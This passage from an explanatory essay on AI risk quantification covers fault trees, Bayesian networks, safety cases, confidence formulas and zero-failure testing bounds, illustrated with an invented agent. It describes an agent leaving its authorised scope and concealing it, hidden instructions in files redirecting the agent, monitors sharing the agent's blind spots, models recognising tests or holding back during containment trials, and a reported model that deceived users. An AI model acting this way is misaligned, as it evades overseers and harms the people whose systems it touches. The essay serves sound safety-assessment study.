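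The workshop also revealed a general problem with chains of premises. The premise that aligned systems are much harder to build could be true in a world where every powerful system is misaligned, but also in one where careful companies run aligned systems that help defend against a reckless competitor's system. Anyone estimating the next premise has to average over all these worlds in their head, whereas a branching diagram can keep them separate.

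### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Two kinds of connection, called gates, join the causes. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it occur. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, its probability is

p₁ × p₂.

The event above an OR gate happens if at least one cause occurs. For independent causes its probability is

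1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

In a fault tree for the example agent, "serious intrusion" could stand above an OR gate with three routes. The agent may leave its scope on its own initiative, which the chain put at 1.35%. An outsider may hide instructions in a file that the agent reads. If such a file has a 20% chance of reaching the agent, and the agent then has a 10% chance of following the instructions and causing a serious intrusion, an AND gate gives 2%. The agent may also enter the wrong company's server by mistake, with a probability of, say, 1%. Together, the three routes have a probability of 1 − 0.9865 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 4.3%, of which the original chain covered less than a third.

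An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. The assessor's chain is one path through such a tree. There is an 82% chance that the agent makes no attempt, 12.6% that the safeguards stop it, 4.05% that it gets through without serious results, and 1.35% that it gets through with serious results. The tree also shows that attempts are far more likely than serious intrusions, so attempts are the better event to watch for in the logs.

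Both gate formulas can be badly wrong if one fault disables several safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the network filter and the monitoring system each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a faulty update that switches off both at once, and separate faults account for the rest of each system's 10%. Each system's separate faults then have a probability of about 8.2%, and the chance of losing both safeguards is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082², or about 2.7%. Adding the second safeguard still reduces the risk from 10% to 2.7%, but the true risk is almost three times what the simple formula gives.

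Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this kind of dependence. AI safeguards may be especially prone to it. If the example agent's monitoring system runs on a copy of the agent's model, a disguised command that one copy fails to detect may also get past the other.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities that influence one another. Each quantity has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. The network can therefore represent the suspicion that an agent willing to leave its scope is also good at hiding.

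Suppose there is a 25% chance that the example agent is evasive, meaning it tends to conceal what it is doing. The company can't observe this tendency directly.

| | Evasive | Not evasive |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 25% | 75% |
| Attempts to leave its scope when that would help | 50% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail to stop an attempt | 60% | 20% |

Averaged over the two kinds of agent, the chance of an attempt is 20% and the chance that the safeguards fail is 30%, exactly as in the original chain. But the two go together. The chance of an attempt that gets through is

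0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.09.

Multiplying the separate averages would give only 0.06. With the first and last steps unchanged, the answer to the example question becomes 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.25, or about 2.0%. This is between the earlier 1.35% and 2.7% because an agent that makes an attempt is probably, but not certainly, evasive.

The same table shows how to respond to new evidence. Suppose the agent makes an attempt in its second month and the safeguards stop it. An evasive agent would produce this result with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and an ordinary one with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is evasive rises from 25% to

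(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.08), or 45%.

The chance that the safeguards would fail against the next attempt is now 38%, up from the assessor's initial 30%. A company that looked only at its safeguards might count the blocked attempt as a success and lower its estimate.

A network requires more inputs than a chain, and all seven in this example are guesses. An event with ten yes-or-no causes would need a table of 1,024 probabilities. Analysts therefore leave out weak connections, and each omission is an assumption that others may dispute.

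### Wisakanto's adaptation for AI

These techniques belong to probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers can't apply it to AI unchanged because a modern AI model has no separate parts whose failure rates an analyst could combine, and it can fail in ways missing from the diagram. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

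The framework starts from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors check each of these aspects for hazards. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working both forward from the hazard and backward from the harm, much as event trees and fault trees do. For each scenario, they record the evidence and assumptions and choose a likelihood band and a severity band. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

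The likelihood of harm from misuse is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. For the example agent, an assessor might estimate these at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, for a likelihood of 1.8%.

The bands span whole orders of magnitude because Wisakanto and colleagues don't think anyone can justify precise probabilities for new or rare events. If one band runs from 1% to 10%, all the chain's results so far, from 1.35% to 9.7%, fall into it. The assessor can choose that band without knowing whether the safeguards fail 30% or 60% of the time. But the company could make the agent several times safer without changing its band. Wide bands also don't correct for a route that every assessor has overlooked, so they may all agree on a band that is too low.

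### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The non-profit SaferAI published a methodology in December 2025 that aims for finer detail. Murray and colleagues divide a type of harm into scenarios according to who attacks, whom they attack and by what means. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. They make these estimates first without AI, as a baseline, and then with an AI model that has a given score on a test of its abilities. Their companion risk models apply the method to cyberattacks and measure the damage in US dollars.

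In an invented scenario, ten criminal groups each make six attempts a year to attack large companies. To succeed, a group has to create working malware, get it into the company's network and stay undetected long enough to do damage. The probability of creating the malware without AI help is 25%, a figure published in the earlier elicitation study with Cybench puzzles. If the other two steps have probabilities of 40% and 20%, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The 60 attempts then lead to an average of 1.2 successful attacks a year, and at $5 million each, the expected annual damage is $6 million.

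At 32.5%, the midpoint of the range that experts in that study gave for the AI models of the time, the expected damage rises to $7.8 million. If AI also saves the groups enough time to make twice as many attempts, the expected damage reaches $15.6 million. In this scenario, the number of attempts matters more than the improvement in malware, but a test of hacking skill provides little direct information about how many attempts groups will make.

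| | Without AI | Better malware | Better malware and twice the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Expected damage per year | $6 million | $7.8 million | $15.6 million |

Expected damage is 2.6 times as high in the last column as it is without AI, but the chance of a very bad year grows much more. If attacks succeed independently of one another, the chance of at least five successes in a year, which would cause at least $25 million in damage, rises 29-fold, from about 0.7% to about 20%. A government that worries mainly about very bad years would care more about this increase than about the rise in expected damage.

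SaferAI's method produces statements of this form, such as a given chance that the damage will exceed a given sum. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them, repeating this thousands of times, whereas the invented scenario uses a single figure for each input. Bates used the same kind of simulation, and the results depend just as much on whether high values for one input tend to go with high values for another. For example, a skilled group probably does better at every step and also makes more attempts.

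### Measured and elicited inputs

Very few of the inputs to these models are measurements. Carlsmith's six probabilities are his own judgements, and Bates's are survey answers. SaferAI's method measures the AI model's test score, but its estimates of how that score affects attackers come mostly from experts, or from language models standing in for them. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm caused with AI to check the results properly. They contrast their work with a study that based its attack scenarios on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI. Even in that study, experts judged which steps used at least a tenth of the attackers' resources.

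The company behind the example agent could do somewhat better. It could use old maintenance records to count how often leaving the authorised scope would have made a task easier. It could place the agent in a simulated network to see how often it tries to leave that scope, although the agent might behave differently if it recognises the test. Staged intrusions would show how often the safeguards fail. The company would still have to judge how often an intrusion turns out to be serious, because that depends on what other people keep on their servers.

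A detailed model helps the assessor decide which of these to study first. In the original chain, she might be sure that the first figure is between 0.8 and 1, which can change the answer by a factor of only 1.25. If she thinks the second is between 0.02 and 0.5, it can change the answer by a factor of 25. Testing how often the agent makes an attempt is then far more useful than searching old maintenance records.

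Murray and colleagues point out that models of this kind can also be publicly proven wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the recorded damage stays the same, its builders have to look for the mistake. A prediction that the damage will grow "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

### Routes that nobody listed

A fault tree assigns zero probability to any route that nobody has listed. The 4.3% for the example agent covers three routes. If the company has overlooked a fourth, the true risk is higher, even if the figures for those three are correct. Adding detail to the listed routes doesn't correct this and may make the analysis look more complete than it is.

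Wisakanto and colleagues try to overlook fewer routes to harm by having assessors go through an AI system's abilities systematically, rather than consider only the dangers people already talk about. They recommend leaving an ample margin in the estimate for routes that remain unforeseeable. Murray and colleagues select representative scenarios because nobody could model all of them, so their totals depend on how much of the harm those scenarios cover.

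The company could base its margin on past incidents. Suppose it collects 20 serious intrusions by other agents and asks people who have not seen them to list the possible routes. If the list covers 15 of the 20, it misses a quarter. If the list for the example agent would miss the same share of the risk, the estimate rises from 4.3% to 4.3% / 0.75, or about 5.7%. This is better than adding an arbitrary amount, but it may still be too little, since a more capable agent can find routes that no earlier agent could use.

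## Safety cases and the confidence they support

A fault tree produces a probability, but it doesn't show why anyone should accept its inputs or believe that its list of routes to failure is complete. In a safety case, a developer writes down those reasons so that others can challenge them. The case argues step by step from evidence to a conclusion called the top claim. In an earlier example, an assessor was 70% confident that the example agent makes serious intrusions in no more than 1 in 1,000,000 tasks. A safety case for that claim would have to justify the assessor's 70% confidence.

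The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Other British industries followed after a committee on workplace safety concluded in the 1970s that fixed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA). A safety case instead requires the operator to make and defend its own safety argument.

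### From evidence to top claim

Suppose the company splits its top claim by the three routes in the example agent's fault tree: the agent's own initiative, hidden instructions and mistaken entry. The safety case then needs a subclaim for each route, stating that the route very rarely leads to a serious intrusion.

To test for mistaken entries, the engineers run 500 staged tasks in a copy of a customer's network and log every server the agent enters. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes a "measured claim", which describes such evidence, from a "useful claim", which states what the evidence means. Here the measured claim is that the agent entered only approved servers in the 500 tasks. The logs directly support this claim, and anyone can check it against them. The company needs the useful claim that the agent will rarely enter the wrong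 server in real work, and inferring that from the measured claim takes an argument.

That argument holds only under certain conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby collect in a sideclaim. Here, the conditions are that the staged network resembles real ones and that the agent did not recognise the test. The step that joins the three routes also has a sideclaim, which is that no other route exists. Someone has to defend this assumption and say how confident they are in it.

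Reviewers then look for defeaters. Some are reasons to think that a claim is false, such as a log entry that shows the agent inside a stranger's server. Others are reasons to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the objection that 500 tasks are far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. The company has to refute each defeater, change the agent or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt and show that the risk is negligible. The number of residual doubts also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

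Some engineers measure progress on a safety case by counting the objections, or defeaters, they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. The score rises as reviewers find and resolve more defeaters, but nobody has defined how much confidence each one adds. If the unresolved defeater is that the agent recognised the test, resolving the other nine adds little confidence.

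Barrett and colleagues, whose simulated expert panel estimated the probability of eight defeaters, advise developers to bring in outsiders explicitly to find flaws. They also propose that developers prioritise defeaters by how likely each is to hold, how much it would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The company should check early whether the agent recognised the test, because the check may take a few days and a positive result could invalidate the whole case.

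### The cyber-misuse argument

Barrett and colleagues tested these ideas on a published template for an "inability" argument, meaning an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. A developer whose system has that ability needs to argue instead that safeguards control the system or that people can trust it not to misuse its abilities. The example agent has network access and can run commands, so its company would need an argument from control or trust.

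The template's top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two subclaims support it. One is that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

These claims need different amounts of evidence. A developer can give attackers' tasks to people with and without the AI system and compare the results, but no list of tests can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The word "unacceptable" also needs a definition before anyone can refute the top claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer could instead claim a numerical limit, for example that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no higher than a stated value. This claim is weaker than "no risk", so the same evidence would justify more confidence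 in it.

### Why Assurance 2.0 checks the logic first

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It requires mainly deductive arguments. In a deductive step, if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, the parent claim must be true. The method also requires that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. Assessors assign probabilities only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters.

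The order matters because calculated confidence can be high even when the argument fails. Suppose a claim needs 20 subclaims, and an assessor has 99% confidence in 19 of them and 5% in the last. The average is 94%. Graydon and Holloway used cases like this to criticise several methods of calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their assessors would never reach the calculation, because nobody could judge the last subclaim to be true.

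This reply works for a subclaim at 5%, but less well for one at 60%, which an assessor might accept as probably true. The average would then be 97%, but the parent claim needs all 20 subclaims, so the justified confidence in it can't exceed 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to help readers notice weak subclaims that passed the logical check, which requires showing the 60% as well as the average.

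Assessors also have to check whether evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby give an invented example in which a correct program has a 98.5% chance of passing its tests, but a faulty one still has a 33% chance because the testers compare its output with an unreliable set of answers. After a pass, the program is 99.5% likely to be correct. Their inputs imply that it was already 98.5% likely to be correct before the test, so most of this confidence does not come from the pass, which only tripled the odds.

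In the same example, the testers could first check that the program's specification is clear enough to test. A faulty program would then pass only 13% of the time, and a pass would multiply the odds that the program is not faulty by more than seven. For the example agent, a clean result in the staged network is weak evidence of safety if an agent that breaks into real servers would probably have behaved well in the staged network too.

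### Formulas for combining confidence

Once the logic holds, the assessor assigns a confidence to each bottom-level claim and works upwards. Suppose a parent claim has three subclaims with confidences c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0.85 and c₃ = 0.8, so the doubts d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

If the parent claim needs all three subclaims to be true, the most cautious rule is the sum of doubts:

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

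If the doubts add up to more than 1, the result is 0. The confidence can't be lower than this result, however the subclaims depend on one another, because in the worst case no two subclaims are ever false together and the doubts add up. Mathematicians call such a limit a Fréchet bound. The upper bound is the smallest of the three confidences, 0.8. An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can say only that the confidence lies between 0.55 and 0.8.

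If the subclaims are independent, the assessor can use the product:

c₁ × c₂ × c₃ = 0.612.

If they build on one another, the right rule is the conditional chain, as it was for the example agent's four steps to an intrusion. Bloomfield and Rushby use 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 for the third given both:

0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.

The result is higher than the product because these subclaims tend to be true together.

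The weighted partition is for subclaims that cover separate situations, of which exactly one will arise. Each confidence then counts in proportion to the weight of its situation. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2,

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.865.

(Bloomfield and Rushby print the last two confidences the other way round, which would give 0.86.)

Finally, the three subclaims may be separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, each of which would be enough if it held. The conclusion is then in doubt only if all three fail. If they fail independently, the assessor can use the product of doubts:

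1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ = 0.997.

The same three inputs therefore give anything from 0.55 to 0.997. The last column of the table shows the effect on the example question. As in the earlier calculation, the chance of an intrusion is at most 9.5% if the top claim is true and, in the worst case, 100% if it is false.

| Rule | Assumption | Confidence | Upper limit for the example question |
|---|---|---|---|
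| Sum of doubts | All subclaims needed, any dependence | 0.55 | 50% |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.612 | 45% |
| Conditional chain | All needed, each builds on the last | 0.761 | 31% |
| Weighted partition | Exactly one situation arises | 0.865 | 22% |
| Largest confidence | Any one is enough, complete overlap | 0.9 | 19% |
| Product of doubts | Any one is enough, independent | 0.997 | 9.8% |

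Each of these rules describes a different kind of argument, so the company has to use the one that matches its own. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the weighted partition for arguments divided by hazard, but it doesn't fit a claim about the example agent's three routes over 100,000 tasks. The agent will probably meet all three situations in that many tasks, and a failure in any of them is enough for a serious intrusion. The top claim therefore needs all three subclaims, so its confidence can't exceed 0.8, and 0.865 is too high. The weighted partition would suit a claim about a single task that involves only one of the routes.

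Multiplying doubts also requires care. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code (leftover instructions that should never run). Testing gives them 95% confidence, and analyzing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Independence matters more when the confidences are low. Two lines of evidence at 49% each give 74% by this rule, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all.

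Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by the confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls from 99.5% to just under 90%. The engineers now have less confidence than the 95% they had from testing alone, although the second method found nothing wrong. The multiplication is cautious because it gives the claim no credit if the sideclaim is false. But even if the methods overlapped completely, testing would still support 95%. Including that case gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

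### Barrett's calculation

When Barrett and colleagues did their study, Assurance 2.0 could combine confidence across components only by adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences. They applied both rules to a fragment of the cyber-misuse case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. The two rules agree closely at that level, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9% and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 90% confidence in each component, adding the doubts would give 30% confidence in the claim, and multiplying would give 48%.

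In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) report that six published safety cases contained on average about 131 pieces of evidence and residual doubts. If a top claim needed all 131 to hold, with 99.3% confidence in each, multiplying the confidences would give 40% confidence in the claim, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% would give 8%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% even for single components, especially those that concern future events.

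Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the result falls with every layer of the argument and hardly reflects its structure. Their objection is fair when some subclaims are alternative lines of evidence. But when the top claim needs every component, the low result is right, or at least a warning, and averaging instead would hide the doubts without removing them. Barrett and colleagues see more promise in supporting the same claim with several diverse arguments.

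They also examined the developer's claim that it would take a dangerous function out of service within a week if someone used the AI system for a new kind of attack. Three subclaims support this, and their time limits add up to seven days.

| Subclaim | Time limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack | One day | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case after detection | Five days | 81% |
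| The developer takes the system offline once the top claim is false | One day | 56% |

The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. The product of the confidences is about 22%. The 0 means that these three figures don't guarantee any confidence above 0 if we don't know how the subclaims depend on each other, not that the developer will certainly fail. The upper bound is 48%, the confidence in detection.

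Multiplying the three subclaims' probabilities would usually require them to be independent, which they are not, since nobody can respond to an attack that nobody has noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless call the 22% exact. The second subclaim concerns only attacks that monitoring has detected, and they read the third as assuming that both earlier steps have succeeded. The figures are therefore conditional probabilities, which can be multiplied without assuming independence.

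However, only the multiplication is exact. The third subclaim refers to the top claim becoming false, which could also happen without anyone detecting an attack. If the 56% included such cases, that figure would be too low to use in the chain. Before multiplying, an analyst should ask the people who gave the estimates which situation they had in mind.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments. Most of the inventors had shown only that their method gave a plausible answer in one worked example, and only two had attempted any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway found cases in which nine of the twelve methods give absurd answers, usually by slightly changing the inventors' examples. They argue that one plausible answer isn't enough to show that a method is trustworthy. Once a counterexample shows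 that it sometimes isn't, they say, its supporters have to prove that it works well on average.

In their simplest counterexample, an analyst raises the average confidence in an argument by dividing it differently. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average of the eleven is 90.9%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

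Bloomfield and Rushby consider this counterexample contrived. They reply that if engineers divide a test campaign into ten parts, each part justifies less confidence than the whole. Confidence in each part would have to fall to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%. That could happen with one campaign cut into ten, but not with a system of ten thoroughly tested components. A better answer is to split the original half of the weight among the ten parts, at 5% each. The result then stays at 72.5% however finely the analyst divides the argument. The counterexample is a good reason not to use equal weights by default.

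Another counterexample concerns an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. The middle column of the table shows the results of Zhao and colleagues' method, one of the twelve, for different levels of confidence that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply that confidence by the 90% that Zhao and colleagues assumed for the elimination of the listed hazards.

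| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Zhao and colleagues | Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

In the last row, the engineers are almost certain that they have missed a hazard, but the older method still gives 86% confidence that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby get much more sensible figures, and would reject the argument in that row before calculating anything. The same multiplication would apply to the example agent. If the company is 90% confident in the combined subclaims about the three routes but only 75% confident that no fourth route exists, its confidence in the top claim is 67.5%.

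These replies show that Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas avoid several known absurdities. But Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or studies of past cases before anyone relies on such numbers to put a critical system into service, and the replies provide neither. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the logic and the search for defeaters as the main test. They use the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering, and don't claim that the numbers are enough to justify a release decision.

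Even that advice can depend on the rule. Suppose the company can afford to raise one of the three confidences, 0.9, 0.85 or 0.8, by five percentage points. If the confidences are multiplied, improving the weakest subclaim helps most, adding 3.8 points to the result compared with 3.4 for the strongest. Under the weighted partition, improving the strongest adds 2.5 points and improving the weakest adds only 1, because the weakest has the smallest weight. The company has to settle how its subclaims relate before it can use the numbers to decide where to spend its money.

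### How much work the numbers take

Practitioners often cite the extra effort as a reason not to calculate confidence. Diemert and Weber estimated this effort for a safety case of about 350 elements. They compared three methods: a Bayesian network; a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some belief uncommitted; and their own method, Certus, in which assessors choose verbal levels of belief and write rules for combining them. In typical use, software supplies standard settings, and only one step in five needs detailed attention.

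| Method | Decisions in typical use | Hours in typical use | Decisions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

Diemert and Weber calculated the hours by assuming five minutes for a judgement about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for any other decision, and they acknowledge that they chose both figures by intuition. At five minutes each, the 132 pieces of evidence take 11 hours, which is most of the total for Certus and the Bayesian network. The Dempster–Shafer method takes about twice as long, mainly because assessors make two five-minute judgements per piece. If judging a piece of evidence took two hours, Certus would need about 266 hours and the Bayesian network 267, so the small advantage of Certus, which is Diemert and Weber's own method, would no longer matter.

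Two hours may still be too little for AI, since deciding whether the example agent recognised a test could take a separate study. The estimate is most useful for showing that the arithmetic takes little time compared with judging the evidence. Researchers also continue to propose more detailed calculations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), for example, carries separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty through the entire argument, so assessors have more to judge for each piece of evidence.

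### Are AI safety cases real safety cases?

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but would probably need significant research breakthroughs to write them for future systems. AI systems have opaque inner workings and open-ended uses, so it is hard to predict how they will cause harm.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, object to how AI researchers have used safety cases. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases consider only the decision to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but rely mainly on design decisions that make failure unlikely.

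Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber-misuse template because it connects the subclaim about new kinds of cyberattack directly to evidence, without an argument for why the evidence supports it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the template lacks the step from a measured claim to a useful one. Such gaps can lead to what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to confirm a decision it has already made.

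Their most important point is that the long record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, which AI researchers often cite to justify using them, supports the methods those industries used. An AI developer who uses the name without the methods can't claim that record. This seems right, but following the older practice more closely would not give AI developers the same assurance. Aircraft engineers know which design choices prevent which failures, but the company behind the example agent could describe every training decision it made and still not know which of them, if any, keeps the agent inside its scope.

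A safety case can also fail because the people who rely on it don't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this danger is growing as companies hurry their decisions and use AI to write the documents. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. A manager at the example agent's company might have to predict what would happen if a customer added a server that the filter doesn't cover.

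The team worked through the example of an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Looking for simplifications that might not be "true enough" led the team to change the argument, which improved the safety case. The team also designed tests for decision-makers but has not yet tried them on any, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands the case from one who has only learned the right answers.

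OpenAI has since proposed that developers make a safety case for training a new frontier model as well as for releasing one. It made the proposal around the time it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had deceived users more than its predecessor in internal tests and had gone beyond its authorised scope. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was not sure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

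According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before outside customers could. This partly answers the objection that AI safety cases start too late. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains new ones. This is a search for defeaters, but if a model deliberately held back, the containment would look stronger than it is.

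OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. As with the example agent's filter and monitoring system, a common cause could defeat several layers at once. For example, a model that conceals its reasoning might pass the alignment tests, escape the monitors and hide its attempts to leave the closed environment. A safety case that treats the layers as independent needs a sideclaim, backed by evidence, that this will not happen.

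## What testing without failures can show

A test task is clean if the agent makes no serious intrusion during it. One objection to the safety case for the example agent was that 500 clean tasks are far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. A short calculation shows how many would be enough.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every task carries the same chance p of a serious intrusion, independently of the others, and the test tasks are a fair sample of the agent's real work. The chance that n tests are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean series becomes, so engineers look for the value of p at which its chance has fallen to 5%:

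(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on p, the rate of serious intrusions per task, is 0.6% after 500 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 100 serious intrusions in 100,000 tasks. The agent may be far safer, but 3,000 clean tests aren't enough to show it.

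To bring the risk for the year down to 1%, the company needs to show an intrusion rate of at most about 1 in 10 million, which takes about 30 million tests without an intrusion. If one test ends in an intrusion, it needs about 47 million tests to show the same bound.

Such numbers of tests are easier to reach with software than with machines, because a company can run many copies of an agent at once. If a test takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies would finish 30 million tests in about seven months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or trust a simulation. Writing 30 million realistic tasks would be harder than running them.

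The company could reduce that number by leaving out tasks that give the agent no opportunity to intrude. If only 1 task in 100 offers one, the agent can intrude in 1 in 100,000 of those tasks and still meet the 1% limit, and about 300,000 clean tests would show that it stays within that rate. This works only if the company knows that the other 99 tasks are harmless, because engineers will never test a dangerous kind of task that they have wrongly classified as harmless.

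The 95% in this calculation means that if p were above the bound, a series of tests without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It is not an assessor's subjective probability that p lies below the bound. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) stresses that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both. To get a subjective probability, the assessor also has to state what she believed before the tests.

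### The same limit in aviation

Two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, showed that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that regulators expect of aircraft software. Bloomfield and Rushby restate the argument with current figures in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours comes from the rule that none should occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

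After n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Engineers would need about a billion hours without a failure, or 115,000 years, to have a 50% chance of a billion more. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century.

The 50% comes from a particular starting belief. If an assessor considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the tests, then after n clean tests the chance that the next m tasks are all clean is

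(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With 3,000 clean tests and 100,000 tasks to come, the chance of a clean year is 2.9%, so a serious intrusion is 97% likely. Another standard starting belief, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, puts it at 17%. Both calculations use the same test results, so the difference comes entirely from what the assessor assumed beforehand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that such assumptions can make the conclusion dangerously wrong when there are few or no failures.

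Aircraft still get certified because engineers don't rely on tests alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, studying the design gives engineers grounds to believe the software has few or no critical faults, and tests strengthen that belief.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer who has studied a design may be able to defend a 90% subjective probability that a certain fault is absent. She will find it much harder to say how the other 10% divides among faults that cause a failure in 1 task in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. With conservative Bayesian inference, she doesn't have to specify this division, because the method uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic estimate of safety.

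Suppose the example agent never makes a serious intrusion if the fault is absent, and makes one in a share q of its tasks if the fault is present. After n clean tests, the chance of at least one intrusion in the next m tasks is

0.1 × [(1 − q)^n − (1 − q)^(n + m)] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^n].

The numerator is the probability that the fault exists, stays hidden during the tests and causes an intrusion afterwards. The denominator is the probability that the tests are clean. The most harmful value of q is neither high nor tiny, because the tests would probably have revealed a fault with a high q, and a fault with a tiny q will probably cause no intrusion during the year.

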